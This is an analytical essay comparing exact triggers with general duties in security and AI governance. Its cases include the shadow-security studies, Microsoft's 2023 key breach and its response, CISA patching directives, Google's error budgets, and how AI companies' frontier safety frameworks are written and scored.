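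A larger study, *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), found that employees broke quite exact instructions. It drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. Half the employees shared passwords so that colleagues without the right permissions could get into a system, and 53% had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives because the company-issued encrypted ones were slower to use. They knew company policy forbade this, but thought getting the job done or helping a colleague justified it.

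In one survey scenario, a group with a deadline had to share restricted files, but some members lacked permission to open them and new permissions would take about a week. The most popular response, which 32.6% of employees chose, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. The same people rated the severity of this breach 4 out of 5. All four responses on offer broke the policy, so the figure does not measure how many staff would break it. But the answers show that people who recognise a serious breach may still prefer it to missing a deadline. In their comments, most described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from the breach as only possible.

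Kirlappos and colleagues also mention a company that publicly declared any breach of its "principal security rules" to be grounds for instant dismissal. According to a then-unpublished study, enforcing this specific trigger would have meant dismissing half the workforce every month. Employees could safely ignore the threat because the company could not have kept operating if it had carried it out.

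*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) looked more closely at what employees did instead of following policy, using 118 interviews at a large multinational. It built on earlier work with the same interviews, so it probably overlaps with the 2013 study and does not independently confirm it. All 118 participants understood that they handled important information, and 108 took active steps to protect it. But 53 had found that security measures blocked their main task, and 43 had resorted to practices the company had not approved. One had learned to ask outsiders to change a file's extension so that it would pass the company's filter. Another described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime.

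The researchers called these practices shadow security, because the employees were still trying to be careful. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords they could not remember, then took steps to protect the paper. An employee who used an unencrypted drive might delete the files afterwards, without realising that a thief could recover them.

Company policy also changed as it passed through managers. Sixty-two participants said the organisation communicated poorly about security, and 57 said they worked out what was expected by talking to their manager or colleagues. Managers often decided who could see which data, yet none of the three managers in the sample had received security training. One employee described the resulting practice as "not policy, my own best practice". Two employees with the same request might therefore get different answers from different managers, although nobody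 tested this.

The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The interviewers also did not press them to admit breaches, so the counts of forbidden practices are probably too low. Neither problem affects the main lesson much. The company had told people exactly which drive to use, but some could not comply because the approved drive was too small for their files, so they needed a larger drive rather than a clearer policy.

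Researchers have published much less about how security staff grant exceptions or block releases. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of studies from industry, reports that large organisations often do not know who owns a system or a class of flaw, and that this slows repairs. Large companies also struggle to reconcile legal deadlines for repairs with the need to keep services running. A rule to fix every critical flaw within 15 days has little effect on a server with no known owner. These findings suggest that authority matters separately from the wording of a mandate, but they do not come from comparing companies that differed in only one of the two.

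### Microsoft before and after 2024

In 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told every employee by email that when the company faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". In 2024 a US government panel of officials and industry experts concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from this principle.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group that the board linked to the Chinese government got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let it forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work on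 business and government accounts too.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, but the company stopped doing this after a large cloud outage that year. It did not finish building an automatic replacement system, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The key still worked in May 2023.

Both kinds of instruction failed here. Gates had stated which goal should take priority, but his email didn't specify when any particular person had to act. The retirement date was exact, but nothing happened when it passed. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that an automatic system, or even an alert for old keys, would have made the stolen key useless by 2023. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and recommended that the company publish a plan with specific timelines and hold its leaders accountable for it. It also suggested that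 Microsoft consider prioritising security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive in 2024, responded with an instruction much like Gates's. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, he told employees who had to choose between security and another priority that "your answer is clear: Do security". He added that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems.

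The memo's instruction settles a direct conflict more firmly than "keep risks reasonable" does, but an employee who took it literally would never release anything, because every release carries some security risk. Somebody has to decide which risks are serious enough for the priority to apply, and the memo does not say who.

The accompanying goals were more specific. *Security above all else* (Bell, 2024) listed 28 actions under six headings, and 18 of them included the figure 100%. For example, Microsoft would protect 100% of user accounts with a login method that resists phishing, and keep 100% of security logs for at least two years. Bell, who led the company's security business, also announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress. Executives would review the work weekly and the board would review it quarterly.

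The six headings differ in how exact they are. Every action under monitoring has a 100% target. There is no such target under repairing flaws, where the only commitment is to "reduce" the time needed to deal with serious cloud flaws, without a number. None of the 28 actions has a completion date, although the review board had asked for specific timelines.

A target of 100% also depends on knowing what to count. Suppose Microsoft knows of 1,000 accounts and has protected 980 of them, which it reports as 98%. If it has forgotten another 50 unprotected accounts, the true figure is 93%. Forgotten accounts are also attractive to attackers. Microsoft's goals therefore included complete inventories of its software and infrastructure. By May 2024 the company had removed 730,000 applications that were out of date or did not meet its new requirements.

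Microsoft then extended the priority to its whole workforce by making security a "Core Priority" in every employee's evaluation, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. This addresses one of the problems Kirlappos and colleagues found, which was that companies demanded security but rewarded productivity. The size of the effect would depend on how managers weighed security against a missed launch.

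Microsoft has since published regular progress reports. The April 2025 report covered 28 objectives, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the company's effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is roughly 31,000 years of work, but the figure doesn't measure safety.

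Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close, and twelve as having made significant progress. If the list still had 28 objectives, about one in nine was complete after more than two years, and ten fell into none of these groups. This slow progress does not mean that the goals were pointless, since replacing the login systems of a company this size takes years, and a company that wrote easier goals could have reported more success. But "significant progress" is a loose standard, and Microsoft applies it to its own work.

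There is also disagreement about how much Microsoft gave up for SFI. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the claim that SFI was the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted development of its core software as it had after Gates's email. Thurrott still thought the company seemed sincere. In this respect, the older, vaguer campaign may have burdened product teams more.

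Microsoft needed a severe public failure before it turned a 22-year-old principle into targets that outsiders could check. The case cannot show whether those targets made the company safer, because executives' pay, the management structure and the amount of outside attention changed at the same time as the wording.

### Microsoft's bug bar

Long before 2024, Microsoft had a more exact rule for deciding whether a product was ready. Its bug bar is a table that rates each kind of security flaw, together with a limit on the ratings a product may have when it ships. A typical limit allows no known flaw rated "critical" or "important". The process has four steps:

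1. Early in the project, the product team and a security adviser agree on the bar.
2. When someone finds a flaw, the team works out what an attacker could do with it and what access the attacker would need.
3. The team looks up that combination in the table to find the rating.
4. If the rating is above the bar, the team has to fix the flaw before release.

In Microsoft's sample table for servers, a flaw is "critical" if it lets a stranger on the internet run programs on the machine. If the attacker must log in first, it is usually "important". A flaw with either rating would stop a release under the typical limit.

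The team first agrees on the bar, before it knows which flaws it will find, so nobody can tailor the bar to let this year's worst flaw through. Microsoft advises teams never to relax the bar once they have set it.

The second step is easier to influence. Suppose a tester finds that an outsider can crash a server by sending it a small amount of data. Under the sample table, that flaw is rated important, so the product cannot ship. If the developers argue that the attack would need a flood of traffic and that the server would recover by itself, the rating may drop to moderate, which does not block the launch. They may be right. But the dispute happens shortly before a deadline, and those arguing for the lower rating are often the ones who would have to do the extra work. This is the shading of scores described in the worked example on rules, where the rating changes but the bar stays the same.

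At Microsoft's final security review, a product could pass, pass with exceptions to be dealt with later, or fail. If the adviser and the product team could not agree, the adviser could not approve the release, but the team could ask senior executives to decide. Executives can therefore override the bug bar, but somebody senior has to accept a named flaw to do so. This makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about the flaw than it would be under a general duty.

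An auditor could learn a lot from the flaws that teams rated just below the bar. If many of them were first rated higher, and most of the downgrades came in the last weeks before launch, teams were probably adjusting ratings to meet release dates. Independent staff could then re-rate a sample without knowing the release schedule. It is harder to measure whether the bar reduced the number of flaws that reached customers, because Microsoft introduced it alongside training, design reviews and new testing tools.

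### Federal deadlines for fixing known flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues compulsory orders, called binding operational directives, to civilian federal agencies. Three of these directives have set deadlines for repairing flaws, and each defined urgent flaws by a different condition.

The 2019 directive set deadlines by severity. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw on a system reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix a high-severity one, according to CISA (2022). The severity score estimates how much damage a flaw could do, but attackers never use most flaws, including many severe ones.

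CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, switched the trigger for fixing flaws to evidence of actual attacks. CISA began a catalogue of flaws it knew attackers had exploited, and agencies had to fix each one by a set date. The default was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. The directive explains that attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws, so agencies were spending time on thousands that attackers might never use.

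CISA (2026) issued the directive now in force, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026. It replaced both earlier ones and asks four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

Each question has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations. According to the security company Tenable, the directive sorts these into five levels of urgency. At the top level, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. This level applies to any flaw in the catalogue that gives total control, even on a system that outsiders cannot reach.

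| Directive | What made a flaw urgent | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Severity score, on systems reachable from the internet | 15 days (critical) or 30 days (high) |
| 2021 | Known attacks using the flaw | Usually two weeks for recent flaws, six months for older ones |
| 2026 | A combination of four yes-or-no questions | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade |

The check for intruders corrects a weakness in the older deadlines. CISA found that, of the flaws attackers exploit, they used 42% on the day the flaw became public and half within two days. An agency that always repaired flaws on the third day would still be too late to prevent the first attacks on half of the exploited ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* points out that repairing the flaw rarely removes an intruder who is already inside.

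Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the schedule CISA recommends for these three days. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, an agency should work out whether the shortest deadline applies. During the first day it should save evidence that would disappear when a computer is switched off, then install the repair and contain the affected systems. It should spend the second day looking for signs of an intruder and finish a report by the end of the third. The order of the steps matters as well as the deadline, because an agency that installed the repair first could destroy evidence it needed.

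Another strength of the directive is how it divides up the judgement. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every catalogued identifier, so an overworked agency cannot lower a flaw's urgency by deciding that an attack would be hard to automate. The agency answers only whether outsiders can reach the system. It can honestly change that answer by disconnecting the system from the internet, which may extend the deadline and also makes people safer. It could also get the answer wrong because its list of systems is out of date, so CISA requires agencies to keep identifying exposed systems, let CISA scan them from outside, and confirm their internet addresses every quarter.

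### Whether the deadlines worked

The official figures on the 2021 directive are encouraging. By the end of 2023, federal agencies had repaired more than 12 million instances of catalogued flaws, 7 million of them that year, according to CISA data reported by SecurityWeek. The number of these flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the directive did not bind. CISA also found that organisations repaired catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws.

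As a rough comparison, if federal agencies had improved only as much as the second group, 69 of every 100 long-exposed flaws would have remained. Only 28 did, about 59% fewer. Local governments could consult the same public catalogue, so the difference may reflect the federal duty to act on it. But federal agencies also have larger budgets and may have started with more old flaws that were easy to remove, so the true effect of the duty could be much smaller than 59%.

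A compliance rate would give the share of all affected systems that agencies repaired by the due date, and none of these numbers does that. Agencies usually had two weeks to repair a recent flaw, so an agency that took 40 days missed the deadline but did not count as exposed for 45 days. The total of 12 million has no denominator, and it grows whenever CISA adds a flaw that affects many computers. The nine-day advantage is also hard to attribute to deadlines, since a flaw that criminals are using attracts news coverage and prompt attention from the software's maker.

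The directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies improved anyway, although Edelman's theory predicts that weak enforcement will encourage symbolic compliance. One possible explanation is that CISA could find many unrepaired flaws itself by scanning agencies' systems, so an agency could hardly satisfy it with a symbolic step such as setting up a committee.

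Data on the 2026 deadlines will take longer. Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

When figures do appear, an average repair time will not be enough to judge performance. Suppose an agency installs repairs once every four weeks and new flaws arrive at a steady rate. Half the flaws will wait longer than 14 days, and some will wait about 28, even though the average of 14 days appears to meet a 14-day deadline. For this reason, *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) proposes an audit that records the release calendar. It also separates closing a ticket from getting an effective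 repair onto the machines. Staff judged on closed tickets have a reason to close one as soon as they send out the repair, even if a tenth of the computers were switched off and never received it.

### Google's error budgets

Google's error budgets apply a fixed trigger to reliability instead of security. Developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep the service running worry that each release will break something. A general duty to keep the service "reasonably reliable" would leave the two groups to argue over every launch. Google has them agree on a reliability target in advance, and the gap between that target and perfect reliability is the error budget, the amount of failure that developers' releases may cause.

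For a service that should be available 99.9% of the time, the calculation over 30 days is:

- total time: 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes
- permitted downtime: 0.1% of 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

Suppose the service is down for 12 minutes on day 3 and for 25 minutes on day 14. The team has used 37 minutes of its budget and can still release features. On day 22 a faulty release causes another 10 minutes of downtime. This brings the total to 47 minutes, 3.8 minutes over the budget, so feature releases stop. If the team counts the latest 30 days, the day 3 outage drops out on day 33. The total falls to 35 minutes, and releases can resume after a pause of 11 days.

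An error budget can halt launches without anyone having to decide whether the last release was reckless. It also gives developers a reason to test carefully before the budget runs out, because an outage now means fewer launches later. It restrains reviewers too, because a team with plenty of budget left can take a risk without asking permission, which a cautious reviewer might have refused.

The result depends heavily on the target. At 99.99% the same team would have 4.3 minutes of allowed downtime a month, and its first outage would have stopped all feature releases. At 99.5% it would have 216 minutes and could have kept releasing features. Managers impatient with a freeze can therefore end it by lowering the target. That may be the right decision if customers never noticed the outages, but managers ought to make it when no launch is waiting.

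Many teams count failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. If a service receives 10 million requests in 30 days, a 99.9% target allows 10,000 of them to fail. Ten minutes of downtime uses 6,000 of these at a busy hour, with 600 requests a minute, but only 500 at four in the morning, with 50 requests a minute. Counting requests better reflects how many people the outage affected, although it can hide a total failure for a small group of customers.

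Google's published example of such a policy lets a team release security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems during a freeze. The team may also keep working on features if a company-wide network failure caused it to exceed its error budget, or if the errors did not affect any users. Someone has to establish the cause of each outage before applying these exceptions, and a team facing a freeze would prefer a cause outside its control. Disagreements about the calculation or what should follow go to a senior executive. People therefore still need the general standard, but much less often.

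Error budgets are easier to operate than most security triggers because outages are frequent and visible. A service with a 99.9% target will probably use some of its budget every month, so its team soon learns whether the target is sensible. Data theft may cause no downtime. Even if Microsoft had had an error budget, the hackers who read the State Department's email would not have used any of it.

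A reliability target may discourage security work. Replacing a signing key can interrupt a service, which would count against the error budget that same day, whereas an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. After an outage, Microsoft stopped replacing keys, which fits this pattern, although the review board did not attribute the decision to a reliability target. A company that uses error budgets would need a separate trigger based on the age of its keys.

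### Flaws that no trigger covers

Deadlines for some flaws take staff time away from the others. A team that can repair 100 flaws a week might receive 130 new ones, 20 of them with deadlines. If it meets every deadline, it has time for only 80 of the other 110. Its backlog grows by 30 a week, or about 1,560 a year, while its compliance rate stays at 100%. If attackers start using more flaws and the number with deadlines rises to 60, the team can repair only 40 of the other 70 each week. The backlog grows at the same rate, but a larger share of the flaws without deadlines has to wait.

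*Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few very slow repairs were enough to create lasting backlogs, and other work in which people discovered flaws faster than organisations could fix them. It proposes reserving part of a team's capacity for particular groups of flaws, though so far only calculations support the idea and no organisation has tried it. The 2026 directive deliberately lets agencies leave the least dangerous flaws until the next major upgrade, which is sensible as long as those flaws stay harmless. Under CISA's deadlines, a neglected flaw becomes urgent once it enters the catalogue, but by then someone has already used it in an attack.

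Attackers can also learn what the triggers cover. Microsoft observed in July 2026 that when defenders close one path, attackers move to the next, and that AI now helps attackers find flaws and combine them into a longer attack. Three flaws combined might give an intruder total control even if each alone gives only partial control. A table that rates flaws separately would then rate all three too low.

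The federal catalogue lists flaws by a public identifier, and cloud companies have often repaired faults in their own services without requesting one. The flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes had no identifier, so no federal repair deadline could have applied to it. The lack of an identifier also led the Cyber Safety Review Board to urge cloud providers to register such faults even when customers don't have to do anything about them.

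Security staff at the State Department discovered the theft. They had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual access to mailboxes, and it went off on 16 June 2023. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. They were able to do so partly because the department had paid extra for a more detailed log. No directive had told them to watch for a stolen Microsoft key, and nobody outside the company knew that one was missing. Their success depended on a trigger, but also on having enough freedom to create it and enough time to investigate when it went off.

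## What AI companies' written safety frameworks specify

Federal agencies get their shortest deadlines for repairing a flaw only after attackers have used it. An AI company cannot wait that long if the danger is that its model will help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, so its frontier safety framework has to set conditions for abilities its models may not have yet. These frameworks record what a company has promised, and studies of them cannot show whether it kept those promises.

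### A worked example of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He called the general form an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays the model if they are not ready. His example has five parts:

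1. The threat is that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make one.
2. The capability that raises this threat is advice good enough to give a malicious novice a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
3. The test should find out whether people who have the model would succeed at this more often than people who do not.
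4. The safeguards must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. If the company cannot provide these safeguards, it does not release the model or even store it until it can. This would probably mean pausing development as the capability came near.

For the second part, Karnofsky suggested that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%, and that the novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

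The test is the hardest part to carry out. An exact version would require many people to try to make and release real weapons. If each person had a 10% chance of success and 20 people tried, there would still be a 12% chance that none succeeded. With 50 people, that chance would fall to 0.5%. Researchers can instead give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is also slow and expensive. In 2024 most companies just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

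Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the whole project. A model that does badly on the questions is therefore unlikely to be dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. This test has a clear result only while models fail it. Once they pass, the company must run a much more expensive experiment or rely on somebody's judgement, so the trigger becomes less exact when it starts to matter. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, which makes the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

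He thought the design could appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon, because it provides safeguards, and to people who expect them never to arrive, because they lose little beyond the cost of testing. But he described the early commitments as prototypes and did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies racing for large profits. He also accepted that the commitments might contain an escape clause, which in his version would let a company stop following them if a rival that ignored such limits was close to building a more capable model.

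### Two clauses on cyberattacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a clause for models that could carry out or assist serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's is in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 but was still applying version 2's cybersecurity threshold in September. Google DeepMind's clause is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The table divides each clause into Karnofsky's five parts and also lists who decides.

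| Part | OpenAI, "Critical" cybersecurity capability | Google DeepMind, "Cyber uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Catastrophic hacking of military, industrial or OpenAI systems. Measurable in part: severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High-impact cyberattacks that cause severe harm. Judgement: the clause gives no figure |
| Capability | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Measurable in part: "many" and "hardened" need judgement | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Judgement |
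| Test | Automated tests with scores set in advance, followed by a holistic judgement. Mixed | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds, which may also draw on expert opinion. Mixed |
| Safeguard | Not yet specified for this level | A recommended security level, or other security that the company considers adequate, plus measures that reduce the risk of release to an acceptable level. Mostly judgement |
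| Action if the safeguard is missing | Halt further development. Observable | No external release until the remaining risk is acceptable. The release is observable, but "acceptable" needs judgement |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and senior leadership decides | "The appropriate governance function", which the clause does not identify |

Google DeepMind has only one level for cyberattacks, and it is closer in severity to OpenAI's lower level, "High". At "High", OpenAI may release a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, objected that the framework generally does not state how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

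OpenAI's Critical clause specifies the most exact action in the table but no safeguards. Development must stop "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, though another passage requires it to have sufficient safeguards in place during development. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Nearly 16 months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

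Google DeepMind's clause names a security level, "2+", which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this raised the company's standard for misuse risks. The level is harder to check than it looks, because Google DeepMind adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures listed under them. The company can also accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

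The company may also update the alert threshold after a model crosses it, if it concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. It is also the kind of change that Microsoft's bug bar was meant to prevent, because the company already knows which model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for weaker safeguards depending on what their competitors release. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers other companies' models as part of its ordinary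 assessment, reasoning that one more release adds little risk if a similar model with weak safeguards is already public. OpenAI's announcement would let outsiders know it had used its exception, but Google DeepMind's clause requires no separate announcement.

Neither exception prevents safeguards from weakening gradually. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. Under OpenAI's wording, the first company could lower its rate to 81% if it judged that overall risk would barely rise. If the rival then dropped to 60%, the first company could reconsider its own rate. Each step might add little to the risk the rival had already created, but together the companies would have become much less safe.

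The frameworks also change often. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, or a new one about every eight months. Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad threshold, but the company then assesses few models under any one version, so outsiders get little chance to learn how the company interprets it.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

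*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a framework scored lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". The criteria have different weights, but the four areas they fall into count equally.

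Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
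| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

For the last column, the researchers combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied all the passages behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median. Each passage already appears in some company's framework, which weakens the excuse that nobody could write a stricter one. It does not show that one company could carry out all the passages together.

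Most of the missing detail concerned when a company would act and how it would know its safeguards were good enough. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get round a model's refusals below 1%. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the severity and the probability of a harm.

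OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%, for their promises to stop development if safeguards fell short. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not have to stop if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was "material and unjustifiable".

Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it difficult to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept a commitment. This inference from the texts is plausible, but they did not test it on readers. A noise audit could do so by asking several people what the same framework required the company to do about the same model. If their answers differed widely, the wording would be too loose to predict decisions.

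A more exactly worded threshold might still be a worse trigger if it is met later. OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself has two alternative conditions. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is vague but which OpenAI labels a leading indicator. The second, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is one of the few numerical thresholds in any framework. It is met when the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. After three months at that speed, OpenAI would already have built about three new generations of model.

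### What a low score does not prove

A company's score understates its safety if it takes precautions that it does not publish, and overstates it if the company breaks its promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that reports them. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

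The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn a high score for a precisely defined threshold set so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. A framework containing the exact but misplaced line from the worked example on rules would have scored well, even though that line allowed most of the moderately dangerous projects.

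The scoring is designed to penalise vague wording, so the low scores are not independent evidence that vague wording leads to bad decisions. Showing that would require comparing the scores with what the companies did. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a much younger field.

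Other raters might have given different scores. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the final scores consistent with one another but does not show how much a separate team's scores would differ. The website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them 21% and 20%. Part of the gap for Meta arises because AI Lab Watch assessed more than the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

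Some of the texts are already out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy on which its 34% was based, and Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework two months later.

### Having a clause and having a strong one

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the same twelve companies in a simpler way, by recording which of nine elements each policy contained. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it proposed this kind of policy in 2023, so it has an interest in the idea. Its results look much more favourable:

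| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve policies contain something on accountability, yet in the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues the median governance score was 20%, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy stated an intention to set up oversight, while Stelling and colleagues scored how firm and detailed the commitments were. A company that wanted only to look responsible could include all nine elements of METR's checklist with little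 effort. The checklist is still useful for finding complete gaps, such as the three policies without capability thresholds, which therefore lack a condition that would trigger action.

The two studies also differ on whether xAI promised to halt development under certain conditions. METR did not include xAI among the companies with such conditions, but xAI shared the top score on that subject in the other study. The disagreement concerns xAI's promise that it "may" shut down a "relevant system", which could refer to a model in use or to one in training.

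### Reasons for leaving thresholds in words

The companies' main defence for not setting numerical thresholds is that the science is too immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the difficulty as "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. A company that has never seen a model with a certain ability has little basis for choosing the test score that would reveal it. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds offer flexibility across different models while understanding is still developing. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

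Schuett and colleagues argued that a regulatory rule written too early can lock in the wrong threshold. The same risk is a good reason for companies to describe a dangerous capability in words and revise the tests used to detect it. OpenAI's framework fits this approach, because its threshold describes what a model could do, and the company can replace the test scores that suggest a model has reached it.

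Gaps in the science do not explain vagueness about people and procedures. A company can name the executive who can stop a release, require written reasons when leaders reject a recommendation, or give auditors access without new research. Combining the best existing practices produced a higher score in governance, 75%, than in any other area, but governance was also where the median fell furthest below the combined score. Other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

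### How disclosure laws may reward loose wording

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

A company can reduce this risk by promising less. Suppose it promises to test each of five models every three months, which amounts to 20 checkable promises a year. If it misses one in ten, it might owe up to $2 million. If it instead promises to test "regularly, as appropriate", it could skip the same tests and argue that it had broken no promise. The fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an official finding of a violation might damage its reputation or help people who sue it.

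The law does little to limit this incentive. It requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is stricter. Signatories must define "measurable" levels of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. But "measurable" is itself a vague standard, and its effect depends on how strictly the EU's AI Office interprets it.

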